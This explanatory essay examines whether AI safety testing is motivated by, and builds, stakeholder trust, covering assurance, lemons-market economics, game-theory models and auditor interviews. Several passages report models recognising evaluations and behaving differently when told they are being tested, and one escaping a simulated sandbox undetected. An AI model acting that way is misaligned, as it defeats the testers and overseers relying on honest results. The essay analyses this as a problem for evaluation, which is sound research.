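# Public trust and stakeholder confidence as motivations for AI safety testing

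## What safety testing, trust and stakeholder confidence mean

AI safety testing is any structured attempt to find out whether an AI system causes or could cause harm, before or after its release. Developers, their customers, governments and independent researchers all do it. They want to comply with the law, limit their liability if something goes wrong, and find faults while there is time to repair them. Companies and governments often give another reason, that tests let people trust AI. These people are stakeholders, meaning everyone whose confidence an organisation needs: the public, users, business customers, investors, insurers, staff and governments.

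That reason contains two claims about cause and effect: organisations test because they want to be trusted, and testing raises trust. Either could be true without the other. Both also depend on what a test can establish, which is often less than a lay reader would assume.

### Kinds of test and who runs them

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might measure what share of dangerous requests a chatbot refuses, and because the tasks stay the same, testers can compare one system with another. Red teaming is less structured. People or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, perhaps by presenting a request for weapon-making instructions as a scene in a novel, and the result is usually a collection of failures. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. Some auditors never examine the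 model itself and check only whether the company followed its own procedures. In certification, an independent body attests that a system has met a set standard. It may then allow the seller to display a certification label, a mark meant for people who could not read the test report.

All of this is part of assurance, the wider work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets stated criteria. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government advisory body, took its model of assurance from accountancy. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) lists five elements of an assurance engagement: a relationship between three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. If a bank wants to buy a credit-scoring system, for example, the vendor is the responsible party, the auditor is the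 practitioner and the bank is the user of the assurance. The subject matter might be error rates among different groups of applicants, the criterion a maximum gap between those rates, the evidence a set of past loan decisions, and the conclusion a written opinion. Without the criterion, the auditor could still study the system but could not say whether it passed.

No short list of criteria covers all the uses of large language models, the AI systems that now attract the most attention. A credit scorer has one job, but a large language model answers questions about medicine, writes software and chats with children. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the certification of general-purpose AI among the field's emerging challenges, along with the unpredictability of the models themselves.

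Who runs a test matters as much as what kind of test it is. The developer is called the first party, the customer the second party, and a body independent of both the third party. According to NorwAI, a Norwegian research centre, the third party in the British scheme examines the first party's system and informs the second party, who then has grounds for trust. Developers have the fullest access to their own models and the strongest interest in a good result. They publish much of what they find in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. A customer knows its own use of the product well but can rarely examine how it works. An independent tester has no financial stake in the sale, but where testing is voluntary it can examine only what the developer provides. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic,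 a leading developer, had released a model without giving it to the British government's testing body, the first time the company had done so.

### What a passed test shows

A failed test proves that the system can do a particular harmful thing, because it did so during the test. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one version of the system, with particular safeguards on or off, met a particular criterion on the cases the testers tried.

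Suppose testers draw 1,000 requests at random from real use and see no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the testers can't rule out lower rates with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could pass this test and still give 300,000 harmful answers daily.

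Even this modest inference needs two assumptions. The first is that the test cases resemble real use, which they often do not. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) includes a comment to the US government from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, saying that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. The second is that the system behaves the same way in the test as it would outside it. This is not a concern for most products, but it has become a problem with current AI models.

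In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before release, warned that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning text that the evaluators were reading it.

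The 96% figure measures suspicion, not how often suspicion changed what the model did. Suspicion would not be a problem for testers if the model behaved the same with or without it. The evidence on whether it changes behavior is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, on long tasks where the model had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, which suggests that a safety test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling a model only that it was under evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted performance substantially, and in the opposite direction if the stated objective was false.

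A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a drop that large in a safety test would make the model look much safer than it is.

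Anthropic's investigators read a model's internal states during automated audits and look for cases where the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. They found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices, so an outside reader cannot tell whether to discount the safety results or by how much. The objection seems fair. Anthropic concedes part of the problem in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

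A published number can mislead even when the model behaves naturally. Another of the British institute's experiments tested whether Mythos 5.2 could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. When the model tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, 凤凰网科技 reported, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The sandbox was also the weakest of those simulated, and the developer's safeguards were off. Each of these figures is accurate, but a newspaper reader who saw only one would have more or less confidence in the product depending on which one it was.

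### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is willingness to depend on a system or organisation whose conduct one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is whatever makes it deserve that trust. Trust is justified when the system or organisation is trustworthy. CDEI calls trust in something untrustworthy "misplaced trust", which leads to harm. Refusing to trust something trustworthy is unjustified mistrust, and people who do so lose the benefit of a good technology.

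Calibrated trust goes a little further than justified trust because it rises when a system becomes more trustworthy and falls when it becomes less so. Reliance is what people do with a system, such as following its advice, rather than what they say about it. A nurse may distrust a diagnostic program but follow it because the hospital requires it, and a student may tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable but submit an essay written by one. Studies that measure only attitudes can therefore reach different conclusions about a system from studies that measure only behaviour.

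In a 2013 talk, the philosopher Onora O'Neill explained why the distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters for policy. She criticised the common aim of rebuilding or increasing trust, pointing out that Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him and lost their savings to his fraud. She argued that sensible people want to trust only the trustworthy, and that they do this by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a given task. She would trust a certain teacher to teach small children to read, for example, but not to drive the school minibus. An institution therefore cannot rebuild trust by its own effort, because trust is for other people to give, but it can be trustworthy and provide evidence that others can use to judge it.

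O'Neill's argument implies that average trust is an unreliable measure of whether testing works. If a test reveals that a product is dangerous and the public stops trusting it, the test has done its job, but a survey of average trust would show a decline. She was also sceptical of audit as a remedy. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that targets and inspections can distort the work they are meant to check, and that publishing large amounts of information does not help people who cannot assess it. This is a problem for AI because few people can judge a system card. Most must trust whoever judged it for them, so the question becomes whether the tester, rather than the developer, deserves trust.

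Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and sets requirements for the risky ones. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, they argue that in taking this approach, the EU came to understand the trustworthiness of AI as the acceptability of its risks. They call this a simplistic idea of trust and say the EU is overselling what its regulation can do.

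The objection is strong because someone has to judge which risks are acceptable. *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), The Regulatory Review's summary of the argument, explains that the draft law left this judgment largely to developers, whereas Laux and his co-authors wanted a more participatory process. Citizens' trust in AI also depends on how much they already trust government and the people who build and run the systems. An engineer's finding that the remaining risk is tolerable gives someone who distrusts the welfare office little reason to trust its software. In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's actual trust may stop matching the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

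A defender of the Act could answer that legislators regulated what they could, since a law can require risk controls but cannot require anyone to feel trust. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the Act promotes the uptake of trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust, which gives this reading some support. The argument is a stronger defense of the legal requirements than of the promise that citizens will respond to them with trust.

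### How trust became an official reason for testing

The promise dates back at least to April 2019, when an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The group treated trustworthiness as a precondition for people to develop and use AI, and it set seven requirements, including technical robustness and safety. It recommended testing, among other methods, and also suggested certification, reasoning that most people cannot be expected to understand how AI systems work. The guidelines were not binding, and the Commission later turned to legislation, a change that Smuha and Morandini regard as an important milestone.

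In Britain the argument was openly economic. The minister who introduced the short version of CDEI's December 2021 roadmap wrote that good governance "will create the trust that will drive AI adoption". According to the longer version, organisations that lack confidence in AI will not buy it, partly because they fear a public backlash, and wary consumers will withhold the data that developers need. Neither group can check a vendor's claims, so someone has to evaluate the system reliably, which CDEI calls the information problem, and then explain the result to people with different levels of expertise, which it calls the communication problem. The roadmap also expects this work to become an industry, and points to the UK's cyber security sector, which employed 43,000 people in 2019.

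The American version began with promises from companies. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven firms listed in ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments under three headings:

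- Safety: red-team models internally and externally, for dangers that include biological, chemical and cyber misuse, self-replication and bias; share information about risks with other companies and governments.
- Security: protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft; reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
- Trust: help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images; publish reports on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and limits; give priority to research on bias, privacy and other societal risks; develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

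The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The text listed testing under safety and the publication of results under trust, but the red-teaming commitment connected the two. The companies accepted that robust red teaming is essential for successful products, national security and "ensuring public confidence in AI". But they also recognised that systems may still have weaknesses after robust red teaming, which was their reason for paying outsiders to look for them. The text set no penalty for breaking a promise, though researchers have since scored the companies on compliance.

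In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the fullest official statement of the argument under the title "Earned Trust through AI System Assurance". The agency had received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. The overview, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), rejects the idea that AI companies produce trust. It says trustworthiness depends partly on how well the people who use a system, or are affected by it, can question it themselves or through others. The executive summary, *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), describes how disclosure supports independent evaluation, which then leads to consequences such as liability or regulation. NTIA expected better information to lead companies to compete on safety, and it wanted federal agencies to require independent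 evaluation of some high-risk systems.

NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) cites other products, including appliances with the Energy Star efficiency label, as evidence that such a market can work. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use in a single unit and no similar measure exists for a chatbot's safety. Others doubted that scrutiny would help adoption at all. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that the NTIA report's focus on regulation would not make the United States a leading adopter of AI, and that businesses should hire engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". She favoured voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

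### Two causal claims and the evidence each needs

The first claim, which may be called the motive claim, is that organisations test their AI systems, or test them more, because they want stakeholders to trust them. It is true of a company only if the company would have tested less, or differently, had nobody's confidence been at stake. A company's own statement that it tests for the sake of public trust is weak evidence, since making that statement is itself a way of seeking trust. Better evidence would come from internal documents and budgets, or from cases where the pressure to win trust changed while the law and the technology stayed the same, perhaps because of a scandal, a new demand from customers or a published ranking. Researchers would then have to check whether testing changed afterwards, and whether it changed more than at similar firms that had felt no such pressure. They would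 also have to separate the wish for trust from other motives, above all legal duty, fear of lawsuits and the need to make a product work.

The effect claim is that testing raises trust. The unit of study is the person who learns of the test, and the cleanest design is an experiment in which researchers show a test result to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another. They then compare the groups' stated trust and, separately, their reliance on the system. Outside the laboratory, a test can affect people's trust only if they hear about it.

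A rise in trust would confirm the effect claim as politicians usually make it, but it would not meet O'Neill's standard. To test for that standard, an experiment needs both sound and unsound systems, with honest results for each, and must measure the gap between people's trust in the two. If a certificate raises trust in both by the same amount, average trust goes up but people are no better at telling which system deserves it.

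## Economic theory of reputation and testing

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how better goods can disappear from a market when buyers cannot tell them from worse ones. His main example was used cars, where sellers know the faults and buyers do not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz that year's economics prize and credited them with transforming how economists think about markets.

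The same can happen in the market for AI systems. Suppose vendors have safety-tested half of the systems on sale and repaired the faults they found. Buyers would pay 100 for a tested system and 40 for an untested one, but every vendor claims to have tested, so buyers cannot tell them apart and pay the average, 70. An untested system costs 30 to supply and a tested one 80. Vendors of tested systems therefore lose 10 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers soon realise that only untested systems remain, and they pay 40. If buyers could recognise tested systems, they would buy them at a price between 80 and 100, and both buyers and vendors would gain.

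A larger share of tested systems would only postpone this. If the share is *q*, buyers pay 40 + 60*q*, which covers careful vendors' cost of 80 once *q* reaches two-thirds. At a share of 80%, the price is 88 and careful vendors make a profit. But any one of them could stop testing, cut its costs from 80 to 30 and still charge 88, because no buyer would notice. The problem is worse than in the used-car market because an AI vendor chooses how much to test, whereas the owner of a used car can only sell the car he has.

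Real markets rarely fail as badly as the one in Akerlof's model. Buyers learn from experience, and Akerlof himself discussed guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that counteract the problem. Experiments, including laboratory versions of the lemons market, can test how far people behave as he assumed. The theory fits a chatbot's safety better than its usefulness. A business that subscribes to a chatbot finds out within weeks whether it is fast and useful, but may never find out that it gives one user in 10,000 dangerous medical advice.

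### When a certificate helps

A certificate can solve the problem if careless vendors would not find it worth the expense. Spence called this a signal, an observable act that reveals hidden quality because it costs a poor-quality firm more than it costs a good one.

In the example, buyers would pay 100 for a certified system and 40 for an uncertified one. A careful vendor, with costs of 80, can spend up to 20 on the certificate without losing money. A careless vendor would make 10 without a certificate and 70 with one, before paying for the certificate, so it will go without only if the certificate costs at least 60. The certificate therefore distinguishes careful vendors from careless ones if it costs careful vendors less than 20 and careless ones at least 60.

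Now suppose the certificate requires only paperwork, such as a written safety policy and a named responsible officer, and costs every vendor 10. Certification would raise the careless vendor's profit from 10 to 60, so it applies too. Every system on the market then carries the certificate, so buyers learn nothing from it and go back to paying 70. Careful vendors, whose costs are now 90, leave the market, as before.

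A test creates the necessary difference in cost by failing bad systems more often than good ones. Suppose a careful vendor's system passes nine times in ten and a careless vendor's passes once in ten. If each attempt costs 9, the careful vendor spends 10 on average to get its certificate, while the careless one would spend 90. If each attempt costs only 3, the careless vendor expects to spend 30 and may find it worthwhile to keep trying until it passes. The certifier could prevent this by limiting attempts or publishing failures.

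For the gravest AI risks, a test may not produce that gap in pass rates. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that no behavioural test or red-teaming exercise, however well conducted, can establish that a model has no hidden objectives. Yet governments increasingly want such evidence, and the paper cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 as examples. A model that hid its objectives could behave well during the test and pass about as often as a safe one. The vendors of both models would then pay the same for the certificate, as in the paperwork example but at a higher price. The paper adds that methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence. Because its argument concerns proof that something is absent, it does not affect more ordinary tests, such as one that compares a credit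 scorer's error rates among groups of applicants.

### Why silence does not always count as bad news

Vendors may not need a certifier if they can publish results that buyers can verify. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that, under this condition, even vendors with poor results will end up revealing them.

Suppose five vendors sell systems with safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If no vendor publishes its score, buyers expect 60, so the vendors with 100 and 80 gain by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 40 from the three silent vendors, so the vendor with 60 publishes too. The average for the last two falls to 30, the vendor with 40 publishes, and buyers conclude that the remaining vendor has a score of 20. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, no law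 would need to require disclosure, because buyers would already assume that a silent vendor had the lowest score.

The cost of publishing can stop disclosure before it reaches every vendor. If publishing costs 25, the vendors with 100 and 80 still publish, but the vendor with 60 does better to stay silent and receive 40 than to publish and keep 35.

Buyers also have to know that a silent vendor is withholding test results. Suppose half of all vendors have never tested, that their systems would also average 60, and that nobody can tell who they are. The vendors with scores of 20 and 40 can then stay silent and pass as untested. Buyers expect a score of about 51 from any silent vendor, which is higher than either of those two vendors' actual scores. Vendors can exploit similar ignorance by reporting selectively. A vendor that runs 20 benchmarks and publishes its best five looks good to buyers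 who do not know about the other 15.

Even buyers who could draw the right conclusion from a vendor's silence may not think to do so. If they read the published scores without thinking about the missing ones, they will treat a silent vendor as average, so every below-average vendor gains by not publishing. Restaurant hygiene grades and web seals offer some evidence on how much buyers notice.

Legal exposure may be the most serious obstacle for AI. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, observe that a company that documents its product's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak. A risk the company recorded but did not address can harm it more than one it never acknowledged, while a competitor that says little avoids these costs. Unlike the flat 25 in the example, this cost is likely to grow with the severity of what the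 test found. It can also discourage testing, since a company that never tested has no damaging results to hand over in a lawsuit, although a court might blame it for not testing.

### When testing pays

A vendor that expects no reward for publishing results may still test in order to avoid a scandal. Let *R* be its yearly revenue, *p* the chance that a serious fault becomes public during the year, and *s* the share of customers who would then leave. Without testing, the vendor expects to lose *p* × *s* × *R*. If a test would find the fault in time for a repair, and the whole exercise costs *c*, testing pays when

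*p* × *s* × *R* > *c*.

Two hypothetical companies each have revenue of £50 million, and testing would cost each of them £400,000. One sells software that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Clinicians watch it closely, so the chance of exposure is 10%, and 30% of customers would leave after a scandal. The expected loss is £1.5 million, which is more than the cost of testing, so the company tests. The other sells software that screens job applicants. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed, so the chance of exposure is 2%, and long contracts mean that only 5% of customers would leave. The expected loss is £50,000, an eighth of the cost of testing, so the company does not test. The applicants bear most of the harm, but they are not the customers, so their distrust does not reduce the company's revenue.

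The condition overstates the value of testing by assuming that a test always finds the fault. If the hospital company's test found the fault only a quarter of the time, it would avert £375,000 in expected losses and no longer cover its cost. The condition also leaves out any new customers whom a good result might attract, which would make testing more worthwhile.

Fines can also make testing worthwhile. If an exposed fault brings a fine *F*, testing pays when *p* × (*s* × *R* + *F*) > *c*. A fine of £25 million would make the recruitment company test, because a 2% chance of paying it is an expected loss of £500,000. But the company would then test even if no customer ever left, so the claim that public trust motivates its testing would be false.

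### Games between users, developers, regulators and the media

The condition treats *p* and *s* as fixed, but the chance of exposure depends on whether anyone is looking, and whether customers leave depends on how they respond to what they learn. A research group centred on Teesside University in England has modelled these choices with evolutionary game theory. Players in such models tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better, rather than calculate their best move.

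*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models AI adoption as a game with three players. A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to pay for safety, and a regulator, which could be a private audit firm, decides whether to pay for real enforcement. In the paper's numerical examples, adopting a safe system is worth 4 to the user, while adopting an unsafe one is worth less and may do net harm. Adoption also brings 4 each to the developer and the regulator, whose funding depends on people using AI. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 in one version and 5 in another.

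If users adopt AI regardless of what the regulator does, the regulator earns 4 by shirking and 3.5 by enforcing at low cost, so it shirks. Developers then have no reason to spend 0.5 on safety. A larger fine changes nothing, because nobody imposes it. Users keep using unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and otherwise they stop.

Conditional trust reverses the regulator's incentive. Users now know the regulator's reputation and refuse to adopt if it is bad, so a regulator that shirks earns nothing. The regulator's payoffs when developers build safe systems are:

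| Cost of enforcement | Enforces | Shirks, and users adopt anyway | Shirks, and users refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

When enforcement is cheap and trust is conditional, the regulator enforces. The developer then earns 3.5 from a safe product and 2.5 from an unsafe one that is fined, so it builds the safe one. When enforcement is expensive, the regulator would lose 1 by enforcing and earn nothing by not enforcing, so it doesn't enforce, and conditional trust fails. Getting started is also a problem. The paper's equations imply that, when developers behave well, even cheap enforcement benefits the regulator only if more than one user in eight is willing to adopt, because the regulator needs the income.

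Governments could instead reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch, but this works less well. With the values in one of the paper's simulations, and all users adopting AI, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers cut corners. Once most developers comply, regulators find too few offenders and stop looking, so developers cut corners again, a cycle that never ended in some simulations.

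Users in this game decide only once. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated encounters between the same user and developer, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users adopt without ever checking, and some never adopt. Others check every round and stop using the system after a bad round. More trusting users do the same until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, after which they check only a quarter of the time. The last type starts out vigilant and becomes lastingly distrustful after repeated bad experiences.

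In a typical ten-round example, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round, after a small penalty, from users who never check, but averages only 0.39 per round from users who do, because they leave after the first round.

With these payoffs, if a share *k* of adopters check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9(1 − *k*) + 0.39*k*, which falls below 3.5 once *k* exceeds about 11%. A small minority of vigilant users can therefore protect everyone else. But its members spend resources on checks that mostly benefit other people, and once developers behave well, each member would do better to stop checking.

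The cost of a check therefore matters a great deal. When it was low, simulated developers quickly became safe. At 0.5 per check, vigilance and safety rose and fell in cycles. At 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption then collapsed. Safety was more durable in a version where players learned from their own trial and error, but with the standard settings it still broke down when a check cost 2. Low-cost checks also do not remove the need for a penalty. Bashir and colleagues show that a state in which everyone adopts safe systems without checking is stable only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety.

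Few users can inspect an AI model or a regulator themselves, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds journalists and other commentators who advise them. In the paper, a commentator who investigates always gives correct advice, while one who guesses is sometimes wrong and loses reputation. Investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the sum of the reward for a correct recommendation and the penalty for a wrong one. For example, if half of guesses are wrong, the reward is 5 and the penalty is 1, investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.

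When commentators reliably investigated developers, the developers built safe systems and users adopted them even though regulators did nothing. When commentators reported on regulators instead, the result was much the same as in the earlier game with conditional trust, and this reporting could still fail if regulation was very costly. In both cases, the information has an effect because users are ready to refuse an unsafe product; if customers stayed after a journalist's exposé, the developer would lose nothing.

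### How far the models apply

These payoffs are illustrative rather than measured, so the direction of each incentive is more informative than any threshold. Even the direction depends on assumptions that may not hold.

In the ten-round game, a single check always exposes an unsafe developer. Suppose instead that an unsafe chatbot gives a harmful answer 0.3% of the time, a rate that a test of 1,000 requests could miss. A user who checks ten answers has about a 3% chance of seeing a harmful one. Even if every user checks every answer, the unsafe developer keeps almost all its customers and earns about 3.85 per round, more than the 3.5 it would earn from safety. Users checking on their own therefore cannot discipline developers over rare faults. Someone has to run thousands of tests or pool the experience of many users, and customers then have to act on the findings.

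Another assumption in the 2024 game is that a tester loses money when users stay away. A tax-funded government institute does not, at least not directly. A private auditor often gets its fee from the company it audits, which gives it a reason to be lenient that the game leaves out.

The models also assume that users are free to refuse an AI system, but the job applicants in the earlier example cannot, nor can an employee whose firm has chosen the software. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge further gaps: users cannot choose between rival systems, companies cannot move to a more lenient jurisdiction, and the game does not fully capture the race between AI companies. Competition could strengthen or weaken the incentive to develop AI safely, because it makes it easier for users to leave an unsafe developer but also raises the cost of delaying a release.

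Finally, players may not respond to incentives as the theory predicts. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the 2024 game, with copies of the same model in all three roles. The copies were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts. Conditional trust seemed on the whole to make developers and regulators behave worse. In single-round games, however, it moved GPT-4o towards full trust and safe development, while Mistral Large still showed little trust. This is weak evidence about real regulators. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o mixed the payoffs with what it had learned in training about AI regulation. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how the players reason as well as on their payoffs.

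### The trust gap

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI is already a market for lemons. A firm that pays for red teaming and safety staff cannot charge more for its product, because buyers hear similar claims from every vendor and discount them all. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and investors may not pay for what they say they value. Still, the answers fit the theory that buyers want quality but cannot recognise it.

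The paper also scores ten existing schemes, from the EU's AI Act to corporate toolkits, on how well they inform the market. It rates six as providing no market signal, three as providing a partial one, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for consumers, as providing a strong one. To remedy this, Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent, tiered certification that would cover systems in use, not just models in a laboratory. The higher tiers would require evidence that a system both avoids harm and does good.

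The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as governance documents and monitoring logs. This would make the certificate easy for careful firms to get, but its value as a signal depends on how hard it is for careless firms to get, and they can also write governance documents. Independent verification would help only if the verifier examined results and refused certificates to firms with bad ones. The higher tiers would be harder to imitate, but by the paper's own account there is not yet a mature, widely used way to measure benefit.

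One of the paper's examples suggests that the market's failure need not be permanent. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, began as a voluntary scheme. It became nearly compulsory, without any law, after large business customers started to demand it from their suppliers. Unlike a member of the public choosing a chatbot, those customers had a large stake in the result and enough purchasing power to insist.

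### When checkable criteria displace the others

A certificate that careless firms cannot obtain may still cover the wrong thing. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, examine cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders verify particular claims about an AI system without full access to it. Such a method might let a company prove that the model it sells is the one an auditor tested, while keeping the model's weights secret. The paper identifies systematic fallacies in how researchers turn governance problems into problems a computer can check. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, leaving people to trust a process they should not. Paris and colleagues favour a broader approach that includes non-technical verification.

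Honest developers can also go wrong. Economists have long known that if an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job, employees tend to neglect the rest. O'Neill's criticism of targets rests on a similar concern. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes a version of this problem, "interpretability arbitrage", in insurance and other businesses. A company produces explanations of its AI system that satisfy governance and regulatory expectations without changing the decisions. Its board may then mistake polished charts for accountability.

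Testing need not draw developers' effort away from behaviour that it doesn't measure. Work done to pass a test may also improve that behaviour, and a certifier can change its test cases so that developers cannot prepare only for known cases. But where improving unmeasured behaviour takes separate, expensive work, the lemons problem can return among certified products.

Suppose that a basic system is worth 40 and careful testing raises its value to 100, adding 30 because the system refuses dangerous requests and 30 because it behaves well in conversations that last for months. The certificate covers only refusals. A vendor that drops the work on long conversations keeps its certificate, cuts its costs from 80 to 55 and sells a system worth 70 for 100. In time buyers learn what certified systems are worth and offer 70. The certificate does some good, because certified systems still refuse dangerous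 requests, but a vendor that does all the work loses 10 on every sale.

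## What practitioners say about why their organisations test

If the theory is right, companies should test when a scandal is likely and would drive away many customers. Researchers have mostly investigated whether companies reason this way by asking the people who do the work. Few of these practitioners talk about testing alone. They work in responsible AI, which covers efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent, private and safe, including policy writing and staff training as well as tests. Their accounts of why a company pays for responsible AI are therefore indirect evidence about why it tests.

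### Regulation first, reputation second

Auditors come closest to discussing tests directly. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, by Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, reports interviews from April to August 2022 with 34 people who conduct or coordinate AI audits, at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five had internal auditors.

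Most interviewees said that regulation leads companies to seek an audit. Of the 324 remarks about motives that the researchers collected, 104 (32%) mentioned regulation and 69 (21%) mentioned reputation, the second most common motive. One British auditor explained that companies have many priorities and can pursue only a few, so they choose the ones the law requires. An American complained that companies talk about AI ethics without giving it a budget, and blamed the lack of well-defined regulation.

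Many companies were preparing for regulation that did not yet exist. The law that interviewees mentioned most, the EU's AI Act, was still a draft in 2022. But one auditor thought companies would not "feel the heat for several years", because she had seen little effort to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even long after it passed.

The ranking is rough. It counts remarks, which gives more weight to auditors who said more, and at least 151 of the 324 remarks mentioned neither regulation nor reputation. Some interviewees spoke of a senior leader who believed in the work. An auditor in Singapore said that companies often start out afraid of the media or regulators, then realise that they don't want to use a bad model anyway. There was less agreement that public concern, investors or company boards played a major role, although the interviews took place before ChatGPT brought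 AI to much wider public attention.

Regulation and trust are also harder to separate than the ranking suggests, because governments are among the stakeholders whose confidence a company may want. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies between July and September 2023. Nearly all mentioned legal compliance, and one pointed to fines that could reach billions. But some companies did more than the law required, partly to show regulators that self-regulation was enough and so avoid stricter rules.

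### Reports that stay inside the company

Clients of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed rarely publicised their audits, although a company that commissions an audit to win public trust would presumably want the public to hear about it. Almost every audit produced a technical report, but almost all of these reports were for readers inside the company. The auditors had no control over publication. One suggested that a client could edit an internal report into a version for its website, which might reassure customers or serve as a "sweetener for regulators".

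An unpublished audit can still protect a company's reputation if it finds a fault before journalists do, but it cannot show outsiders that the company is more careful than its competitors. The interviews therefore suggest that companies were trying more to avoid losing trust than to gain it.

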